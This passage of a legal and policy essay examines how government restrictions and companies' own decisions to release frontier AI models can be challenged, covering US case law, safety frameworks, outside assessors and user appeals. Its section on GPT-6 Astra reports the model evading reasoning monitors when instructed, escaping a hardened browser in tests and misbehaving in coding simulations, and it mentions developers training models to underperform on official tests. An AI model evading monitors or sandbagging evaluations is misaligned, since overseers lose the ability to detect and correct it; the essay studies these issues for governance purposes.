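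Another exception covers disputes that end too quickly for courts to decide them and are likely to happen again to the same challenger. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court considered two years too short, so the 18 days of the June order would certainly be short enough. Legion would have had more trouble showing that the government was likely to cut it off again. Anthropic could also have argued that the promises it made to get the order lifted still bound it, though the government would have replied that Anthropic made them voluntarily.

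### What a court can order

When the Administrative Procedure Act applies, section 705 lets a court stay, or suspend, a decision while the challenge is pending. Under section 706, the court can annul an unlawful decision. It can also return the decision to the agency for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit based this choice on how serious the error was and how much disruption annulment would cause. If annulment might expose the public to cyberattacks, a judge could reasonably leave a badly explained restriction in place for a few weeks. The judge should give the agency a deadline, because otherwise the developer gains little by winning.

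The export-control exemption covers sections 705 and 706, so it removes these remedies too. Legion would have needed an injunction. To get a preliminary one, a challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. Legion's "existential" losses would have helped it show irreparable harm, but its legal claims were weak.

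In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that injunctions should generally go no further than necessary to protect the plaintiffs. If Legion had won, it might have regained access to Fable 5 while Anthropic's other customers remained without it.

A court can find that an agency ignored evidence or lacked legal power, but it cannot certify a model as safe, and the model may still be dangerous after the agency loses. A court also cannot normally tell an agency how to use its discretion or make a developer offer a model that it would rather withdraw.

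### Old statutes and new models

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to stretch old statutes. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen objected to paying for federal observers on their boats. The Court used the case to end *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves what such a statute means, though Congress can still give an agency discretion.

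Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher conclude that the doctrine leaves no existing agency able to create an approval system for AI models. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) similarly finds that the Court has left only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

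In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation does not include peacetime tariffs, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. A challenger could similarly argue that a law about exporting technology does not cover the mere use of a model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of export-control law.

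The government would answer that export controls concern national security, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that area. The tariff ruling weakens this answer, because the president had defended the tariffs as a response to drug trafficking and trade deficits.

Anyone challenging an is-informed letter would still have to meet the strict *ultra vires* test. *Changji* contrasted that test with *Chevron*, but the test predates *Chevron*, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 2025, a year after *Loper Bright*. The recent decisions would therefore help a developer much more against an agency subject to ordinary review.

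### Challenging a decision to allow a model

If a citizens' group asks a US agency to restrict a dangerous model and the agency refuses, courts will presume they cannot review the refusal. The Supreme Court set out this presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, a use it had not approved, and the agency declined. The Court reasoned that agencies have limited resources and must choose their cases. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. For example, a law requiring the agency to suspend any model that crosses a published threshold would give judges a standard to enforce.

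The group might do better to ask for a general rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused a request to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, though with great deference. The agency had given several policy reasons for waiting, but had not said whether the emissions endangered public health or welfare, which was the test in the statute.

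If an agency does not respond at all, a court can use section 706(1) to compel action that the agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific steps the law requires. A court could order an agency to finish a compulsory safety test but could not dictate the result. Testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so section 706(1) would probably not help.

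An approval gives opponents a definite decision to challenge, but Congress may have limited who can sue. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a 2025 Supreme Court case, involved a license the Commission had given a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas for 40 years. Texas and Fasken, a local ranching and oil and gas business, had both commented on the draft environmental study. Fasken also asked to become a party to the licensing case, but the Commission refused because Fasken had not shown a genuine dispute on an important point.

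The Supreme Court ruled that neither could challenge the licence. The relevant statute lets a "party aggrieved" sue, whereas the Administrative Procedure Act refers to a "person" aggrieved. Sending comments does not make someone a party. The Court did not decide whether the Commission had the power to issue the licence. Mark and Scher suggest nuclear licensing as one model for AI, so legislators who copy it should decide deliberately how easily outsiders can become parties.

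Opponents of the 2026 decisions to allow models would have had little chance in court. The administration removed no formal legal barrier when it gave OpenAI "the green light" for GPT-5.6, so there was probably no final decision to review. The June 30 letter changed Anthropic's legal position, but the export-control exemption prevents the kind of challenge that insurers brought when the government repealed its seatbelt rule.

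### Risk spread over the public

Even without these obstacles, opponents of a release need standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged decisions to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They did not prescribe or use it, and the Supreme Court unanimously found that they had no standing. It added that they would lack standing even if no one else could sue.

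To sue over a future injury, a person normally has to show that it is "certainly impending" or that there is a substantial risk of it, under *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Statistics can sometimes be enough. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed some continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so a few of them would probably develop cancer because of the rule. The D.C. Circuit accepted this risk as an injury.

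The same calculation works badly for a rare catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 of 340 million Americans at random. The release would cause ten deaths on average, but a group with 500,000 members would expect only about 0.015 deaths among them. That is less than a hundredth of the expected number of cancer cases in the pesticide suit, although the harm to each victim would be much worse. An expert would also find it far harder to defend the 1% estimate.

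An organisation that attackers had harmed using the model could show a real injury. A competitor might show that lenient treatment of a rival was costing it sales, but a court would ask whether Congress wanted the statute to protect competitors. States have had mixed results. Massachusetts received "special solicitude" in its climate case because it was losing coastline, but in *United States v. Texas* (2023), states could not challenge federal immigration enforcement priorities despite the cost to their budgets.

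Congress cannot let everyone sue in federal court, because *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) requires concrete harm even when a statute authorizes the suit. But Congress can let anyone appeal within an agency, where the constitutional rules on standing do not apply.

### Judges or a specialist tribunal

Congress could also create a specialist tribunal to hear merits appeals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses licensing boards that normally have one lawyer and two technical experts. In the Texas case, a board held two days of oral argument just on who could join the proceedings. An AI tribunal could include engineers who read test logs and order new tests. In the Fable 5 dispute, it could itself have ordered the comparison with GPT-5.5.

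Generalist judges have lifetime appointments and a lot of practice at recognising dishonest explanations. Judge Lin found the signs of pretext by comparing dates and reading an email, and engineers would have no special skill at that. A frontier AI tribunal might also have few cases, and many of the people qualified to serve on it would have worked for the companies whose models it judged.

Merits appeals can also be slow and expensive. Until 2017, British telecoms companies could challenge decisions of their regulator, Ofcom, on the merits before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Parliament then replaced this with a standard based on judicial review, after the government argued that the old standard encouraged long and costly litigation.

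In the United States, such a tribunal would also raise constitutional problems. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that executive-branch patent judges could make final decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review. Members of an AI tribunal that made final decisions would therefore need Senate confirmation, and the president might still be able to dismiss them. If they feared dismissal, appealing to them might be little better than appealing to Kessler.

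War on the Rocks published a proposal for a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, instead of relying on emergency export controls and private pressure. A tribunal hearing appeals from such an agency would work best if it decided disputes about test results and narrower restrictions, and left questions of law and motive to the ordinary courts. The tribunal should hear appeals against clearances as well as restrictions, since people who fear a release will seldom have standing anywhere else.

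## Contesting a company's own decision to deploy

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after concluding that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human guidance. People who thought the release was reckless had no government order to challenge. They could ask OpenAI to reconsider, but it did not have to answer.

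### Private companies and the Constitution

The due process guarantee, like the Administrative Procedure Act, binds only government bodies, and the Supreme Court applied this limit strictly in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). A Pennsylvania electricity company had cut off Catherine Jackson's supply, claiming she had not paid, and she argued that she should have had notice and a hearing first. Although the state licensed and closely regulated the company, the Court treated the disconnection as the company's own act, so the Constitution did not apply. An AI customer would have an even weaker argument, because it can usually buy a model from another company.

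Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a private decision can count as the government's if officials coerced it or encouraged it very strongly. This rule might help someone challenge OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, which followed a government request, but it would not help against a release that a company chose freely.

Other areas of law fill part of the gap. Customers can sue for breach of contract, although standard terms usually let a provider change or withdraw its product. Victims of an attack that a model made possible can sue for negligence, and a regulator can pursue a company that deceives consumers about safety. But these claims come after the harm or the broken promise. Before a release, the only procedure is usually the one the company wrote for itself in its safety framework (its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards).

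### Who decides at the three companies

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

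The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But Anthropic needs their approval if it is going ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. This extra check is sensible because almost any developer could use that argument to justify almost any release.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's leadership reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to a February 2025 statement (OpenAI, 2025). The committee is the closest thing OpenAI has to an internal appeal body, but outsiders have no right to bring cases to it.

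OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company could therefore have changed the criteria knowing which model they would apply to. It did not use this opportunity to keep Astra out of the stricter category, and classed the model as Critical two weeks later. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepares for severe risks, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). These conflicting accounts would have made it hard for an outsider to establish who had tested Astra.

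The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for the company's models. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google publishes model cards and reports on its framework tests, but the framework gives outsiders no way to object to a safety case.

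A company can also change its framework. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Changes require the board's approval and a public change log, but people who had relied on the original promise had no vote or hearing.

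Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Many people who worry about AI probably welcomed the pause, but customers waiting for the next model had no more say in it than critics had in Astra's release.

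### The reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra

Astra's system card opened with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a list of seven points about the safety of the launch. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had explained why the company classed the model as Critical and why it thought it could release the model regardless.

The classification is well reasoned, and a reader can follow the argument from the standard to the conclusion. OpenAI quoted its two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough, and described the evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

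The argument about safeguards is harder to assess. OpenAI described several layers of protection and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither document gives a refusal rate that would have been too low. The seven points in the overview have a similar gap.

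| Point | What OpenAI reported | What the overview leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astra meets the Critical threshold, so OpenAI strengthened its protections | How much remaining risk would have stopped the release |
| 2 | It resists jailbreaks better than Sol | How often jailbreaks still work |
| 3 | It received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | How many flags remained, and how bad the behaviour was |
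| 4 | Monitors watch for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools | How much the monitors miss |
| 5 | Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to | How far this weakens the monitors in point 4 |
| 6 | It resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and takes fewer destructive actions than Sol | How often it still fails |
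| 7 | It handles dangerous requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones | What level of safety OpenAI required |

The full card has many of the underlying results, including outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But OpenAI used the overview to tell the public what mattered most, and five of its seven points compare Astra with Sol. This comparison can't justify a release by itself, because a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor may still be more dangerous if it can do much more damage each time.

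In point 5, the most candid, OpenAI admitted that its monitors, which read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, had become easier to fool. It answered that the evidence came largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. That may be a good answer, but an outside reviewer would still want to know how well the monitors work when they see only the model's actions.

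The overview does not state who approved the release, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or what would lead OpenAI to withdraw the model. *Path to Astra* does describe one narrower option that the company adopted, giving only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking features at first. But critics had little time to respond. On September 1, OpenAI would not give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the model came out on September 3.

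### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes system cards, and it issues a risk report every three to six months. In the chapter on misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its argument on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and then lists ways the claims might be wrong. A critic can dispute one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. Anthropic's policy also requires it to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. This comes much closer to an adequate statement of reasons than seven points comparing a model with its predecessor.

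The reports are less useful for contesting a particular release, because they can come out after it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covers the situation on July 15, which he considers a long lag given how fast AI is moving. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model is significantly more capable.

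The reports also cover earlier mistakes. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded the company's February assessment. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. Outsiders could not have challenged the February assessment on these grounds, because they did not know that the filters were off.

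Even the conclusions can be hard to interpret. In late June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had called alignment risk "low" where the body of the card called it "very low". By the time it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can see that the company became less confident, but not what it should have done in response.

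### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish its report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. This timing rule addresses a problem seen in 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must generally describe and justify what they remove.

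Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can act if a company fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company that follows a weak framework and describes its risks honestly has complied with the law, even if releasing the model was a bad decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the documents they write for regulators separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets SB 53 and Europe's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's policy likewise leaves the thresholds in SB 53 to separate compliance documents. A company might therefore break a promise in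 its voluntary policy without clearly breaking SB 53, although misleading the public about that promise could still be illegal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version resembles SB 53. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office to oversee developers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the attorney general challenge the decision to deploy. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban.

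### Employees who object

Employees are often the only people who know enough to object before a release. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

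An engineer outside the safety teams may discover the same danger and lack this protection. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, but New York's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial danger to public health or safety.

Anthropic's policy lets any staff member report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish. They can report to at least one recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board receives quarterly updates. At least 200 employees receive the risk reports without redactions and could therefore challenge a misleading public version.

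These channels work best for reporting broken rules. An employee who thinks that Anthropic followed its policy but reached a reckless conclusion can only submit feedback on the draft report. The executives must pass that feedback to the board, so it is more likely to have an effect than an informal complaint, but they do not have to answer it or wait for the board's view. A simple improvement would be to let a fixed number of safety staff require a written reply before the release.

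### Outside assessors

Outside testing can lead a developer to change a model before release, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. It had tested an early variant without OpenAI's separate biology filters, and that variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that variants with the full public safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

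This process resembles a prior hearing, but OpenAI controlled it. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its summary on December 2. OpenAI could have released the model even if the final report had been strongly critical, and the public would have learned of the dispute after the release.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some assessors deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

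In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such a request is weaker than a right to block publication, but a delay of a few weeks could mean a report comes out after a release instead of before it.

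None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a release or force the company to decide again. The comparison with bank examiners is therefore generous to Anthropic, because a bank examiner reports to a public authority that can order the bank to change what it is doing, while METR's main power is to publish. That power can still be considerable, since customers, journalists and legislators read such reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which could supply the missing authority.

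Anthropic's policy also requires external review of a risk report, but only when the model is highly capable and the public report omits information that matters to judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request other reviews and must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see the report with hardly any redactions and may publish criticism, including of the redactions. However, the executives have already approved the report by the time reviewers receive it. Anthropic must send it to them within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and they then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it hopes to move the review earlier, but until it does, the review will usually come after the decision. An annual third-party audit checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess its conclusions about risk.

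### Users who lose access

A company also makes many smaller decisions about who may use a model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. Users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue. The task stops if software is using the model through OpenAI's developer interface. *Path to Astra* mentions no appeal for those users, or for security researchers who don't get into the programme for advanced features.

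OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal account bans, and Anthropic publishes how many do so and how many succeed. The company that imposed the ban reviews the appeal. Europeans may also have a right to human review under data protection law, which generally applies when a purely automated decision significantly affects them.

An ordinary appeal suits these cases well. A hospital security team that loses access can explain who it is and what it was doing, and a reviewer can restore its account without changing anyone else's. The reviewer should know the reason for the ban and should not be the person who imposed it. Companies could add an outside reviewer for high-stakes cases, as social media companies have done.

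### Private appeals on social media

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about individual posts and accounts. Meta funds the board through an independent trust. It must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the board's broader recommendations within 60 days, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

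Meta's Oversight Board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in roughly 90% of those cases. The board picks difficult and important cases, and Meta often concedes a mistake once the board takes an interest, so this figure does not show how often Meta is wrong overall. Ordinary cases take up to 90 days after selection. The board's first expedited rulings, issued in December 2023 on two videos from the Israel-Hamas war, took 12 days.

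The board's best-known case, and the most instructive for AI, is Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May, the board agreed that the company had been right to suspend him but objected to an indefinite penalty that no published rule allowed. It gave Facebook six months to reconsider. Facebook replaced the penalty with a two-year suspension and published criteria for similar cases. The board made the company choose a penalty and explain it without having to decide how long the suspension should last.

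Meta has complied with the board less reliably on matters beyond individual posts. In 2023 the board ordered it to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board could criticise these changes afterwards but had no power to stop them.

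The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer appeals. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they remove content or suspend an account. Under Article 20, online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and cannot leave the answer entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision isn't binding. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform generally bears the costs if it loses.

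The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed.

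These rates also come from users who thought they had a good case, but tens of millions of reversals show that low-cost appeals can correct many errors. The system works less well where it depends on platforms' cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, found for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, often by default because the platform had not sent it the disputed content.

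The Digital Services Act probably won't help most people whom an AI company shuts out, because it protects users who post content on a service, and a chatbot customer mainly wants to use the company's product.

### One decision that affects everyone

A platform makes millions of similar decisions, so it can learn from its reversal rate and tolerate a reviewer who sometimes gets one wrong. An AI company might make five major releases in a year, so if a reviewer overturned one, nobody could tell from the rate whether the company was careless or the reviewer too cautious.

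The evidence is also harder to examine. A panel can watch a disputed video in a few minutes, but SecureBio needed nearly three weeks to study one category of risk in one model. A panel of generalists would depend on testers like SecureBio. It would also need access to the model before release, which no current appeal system provides.

No one automatically receives notice of a model's release the way a user learns of a deleted post. A company could face thousands of appeals against each model if everyone may appeal, some from competitors. If only customers may appeal, nobody will speak for the people the model endangers. It would help to let the reviewer choose its cases, as the Oversight Board does. The reviewer could then accept one well-supported challenge from an employee, an assessor or an outside expert, and let others add evidence to it.

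Restoring a deleted post harms few people, but withdrawing a model that hospitals use can harm many, and published weights cannot be withdrawn. The most useful appeal would therefore come before release. Reviewers could send the decision back to the company with specific questions and a deadline for deciding again, as the Oversight Board did in Trump's case.

### The case against outside appeals

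Companies can reasonably object that outside review could weaken their own responsibility. If a panel clears a model that later helps someone attack a power grid, the developer will blame the panel. Executives may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. A panel that can only send a decision back to the company reduces this problem, because it never approves anything. Legislators could also specify that a panel's failure to object is no defence in court.

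Liability also affects what companies write. A victim's lawyers will look for internal objections and candid admissions, so a company that must answer every challenge in writing may have its own lawyers draft bland answers. The risk reports show that companies can be candid without legal protection, but they may stop being candid after the first big lawsuit. Legislators could prevent good-faith admissions made in an appeal from being used as proof of negligence. Protecting the underlying test results as well would be too generous, since victims need them to prove their case.

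A more serious difficulty is that the people who trained a model know things about it that an outsider may take months to learn. A confused panel could delay a safe model or demand a useless safeguard. But OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after less than a week of outside testing, which suggests that a narrow specialist can find something useful quickly. Reviewers also don't need to know more than the developer to notice that the developer hasn't explained how far point 5 undermines point 4.

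Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses also applies here. If only one company accepts appeals, it will sometimes wait while less careful competitors release their models. This is a good reason to apply the same procedure to every frontier developer. Anthropic similarly proposes in its policy that third parties should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate.

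## Secret evidence, trade secrets and dangerous details

An outside reviewer cannot correct a mistake without seeing the evidence, but companies and governments both have reasons, some of them good, to keep evidence secret. Secrets differ in who disclosure would harm and how long the danger lasts, so a method that protects one kind of secret may be useless for another.

### Four kinds of secrecy

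Governments classify intelligence because disclosing it could damage national security. Suppose an agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign spy service plans to use a model for hacking. The agency can probably warn the developer about the plan, but if it reveals how it found out, the spies will change how they communicate. Agencies may need to protect a source for decades.

Commercial secrets include training methods, customer lists and the design of safeguards. They need protection from competitors, so officials have no reason to withhold a developer's own secrets from it. A regulator can read them too if it keeps them confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing safety data it had promised to keep confidential. An AI regulator should therefore decide what it will publish before it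 asks for any data.

Dangerous details, such as working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, would help someone cause harm. Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one. The delay works because the details are much less dangerous once the flaw is fixed. It works less well if the same method defeats several companies' models, or if people have downloaded a model's weights, since the developer cannot fix their copies.

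Biological details can stay dangerous indefinitely. In 2011, two teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions but giving the full methods only to selected scientists. Officials did not find a practical way to choose these scientists. The board later reversed its recommendation, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A regulator that plans to share dangerous details with a few trusted people should choose them before an emergency.

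The remaining kind of secrecy concerns the standard itself, such as the test result at which officials will restrict a model.

### Standards that developers cannot read

A decision can be fair even if some of the evidence stays secret. Hiding the standard is much harder to justify, because a developer that hasn't seen the rule doesn't know how to comply with it. The developer may hold back a model that officials would have allowed, or release one that officials then restrict after thousands of customers have come to rely on it. Competitors cannot tell whether officials treated them equally, and people who fear dangerous models cannot object that the threshold for restricting them is too high.

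In June 2026, members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick what guidance would let developers assess whether their own systems might face similar restrictions. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. Such a meeting is a reasonable way to show secret evidence to legislators, but it would not tell developers what to do. Companies outside the federal framework have the same problem, because the government later refused to publish it.

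US courts sometimes object to penalties for breaking rules that nobody could have known. When the dispute over swearing on television returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the Court set aside the orders against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not given them fair notice of its stricter policy. But courts have also tolerated secret rules. John Gilmore refused to show identification at an airport, and the government would not let him read the security directive that required it. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit read the directive privately and ruled against him, partly because airline staff had told him about the requirement. The equivalent for a developer would be knowing which result its model must achieve.

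The argument for secrecy is that publishing a threshold invites evasion. A developer could train its model to do badly on the official test, and attackers could learn which abilities the government does not check. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. But keeping the legal limit secret would not have stopped Volkswagen, because the software exploited a predictable test. Researchers exposed the problem by testing cars on the road.

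Officials can publish the capability and the threshold while keeping the test questions secret and changing them often. The US Federal Reserve similarly long kept private some details of the models it used to test whether banks could survive a crisis, partly so that banks would not tailor their investments to them. Banks sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models for comment. A hidden test can contain mistakes, so an independent expert should check it. If even naming the capability would reveal a military weakness, officials can tell the affected developers privately.

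### Summaries, judges and cleared lawyers

For classified evidence, the simplest technique is an unclassified summary that gives the affected party enough detail to answer the evidence. An official writes the summary, leaving out anything that would identify a source, and someone else compares it with the original. The decision-maker then considers the developer's reply. "A hostile state may be misusing the model" would be too vague to answer, but "In early May, a group of accounts used the model to look for flaws in hospital software" would let the developer search its logs.

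In the *Al Haramain* case, the Ninth Circuit faulted the Treasury for not pursuing an unclassified summary of its evidence, or access for a lawyer with security clearance. In US criminal trials, a summary can replace classified evidence only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". But the government usually writes the summary, and can mislead the other side by leaving out an awkward fact. Sometimes any useful summary would reveal the source, because only one person could have supplied the information.

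Private inspection by a judge, called *in camera* review, protects sources better. The judge reads the government's evidence without the other side present, then decides whether the secrecy is justified and may also decide whether the evidence supports the decision. But the judge hears only one side and may not know what is missing. The Pentagon's memo about Anthropic warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", but Judge Lin found nothing in the record describing, even at a high level, the technology that would make the backdoors possible. A judge reading the memo alone might have noticed that gap, but would not have had Anthropic's evidence that the claim was wrong.

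Lawyers with security clearance can make some of the arguments that their clients cannot make without seeing the evidence. The government investigates the lawyer's background and decides whether the lawyer needs the information. The lawyer reads it in a secure room and argues about it in a closed hearing, but cannot discuss it with the client. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantanamo Bay have worked this way for years. The main weakness is that the government controls who gets clearance, and under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts are reluctant to review its decisions.

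A lawyer may also need an engineer's help to understand technical evidence such as a test log. Some developers have engineers who could be allowed to see it. The Pentagon, for example, had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so it could probably have shown some of the company's staff even classified evidence about their own product. A start-up or a citizens' group would have no cleared engineer to send, and if vetting one took 18 months, few models would still be at the frontier when it ended.

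British courts are more reluctant to show secret evidence to a party's own lawyers. In August 2026 the High Court rejected a "confidentiality ring", a group of people allowed to read restricted material, according to Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure* (2026). The case concerned the inquiry into British operations in Afghanistan and was brought by a man who had held a senior military position there. One reason for caution is that a lawyer may accidentally reveal a secret through the questions he asks his client.

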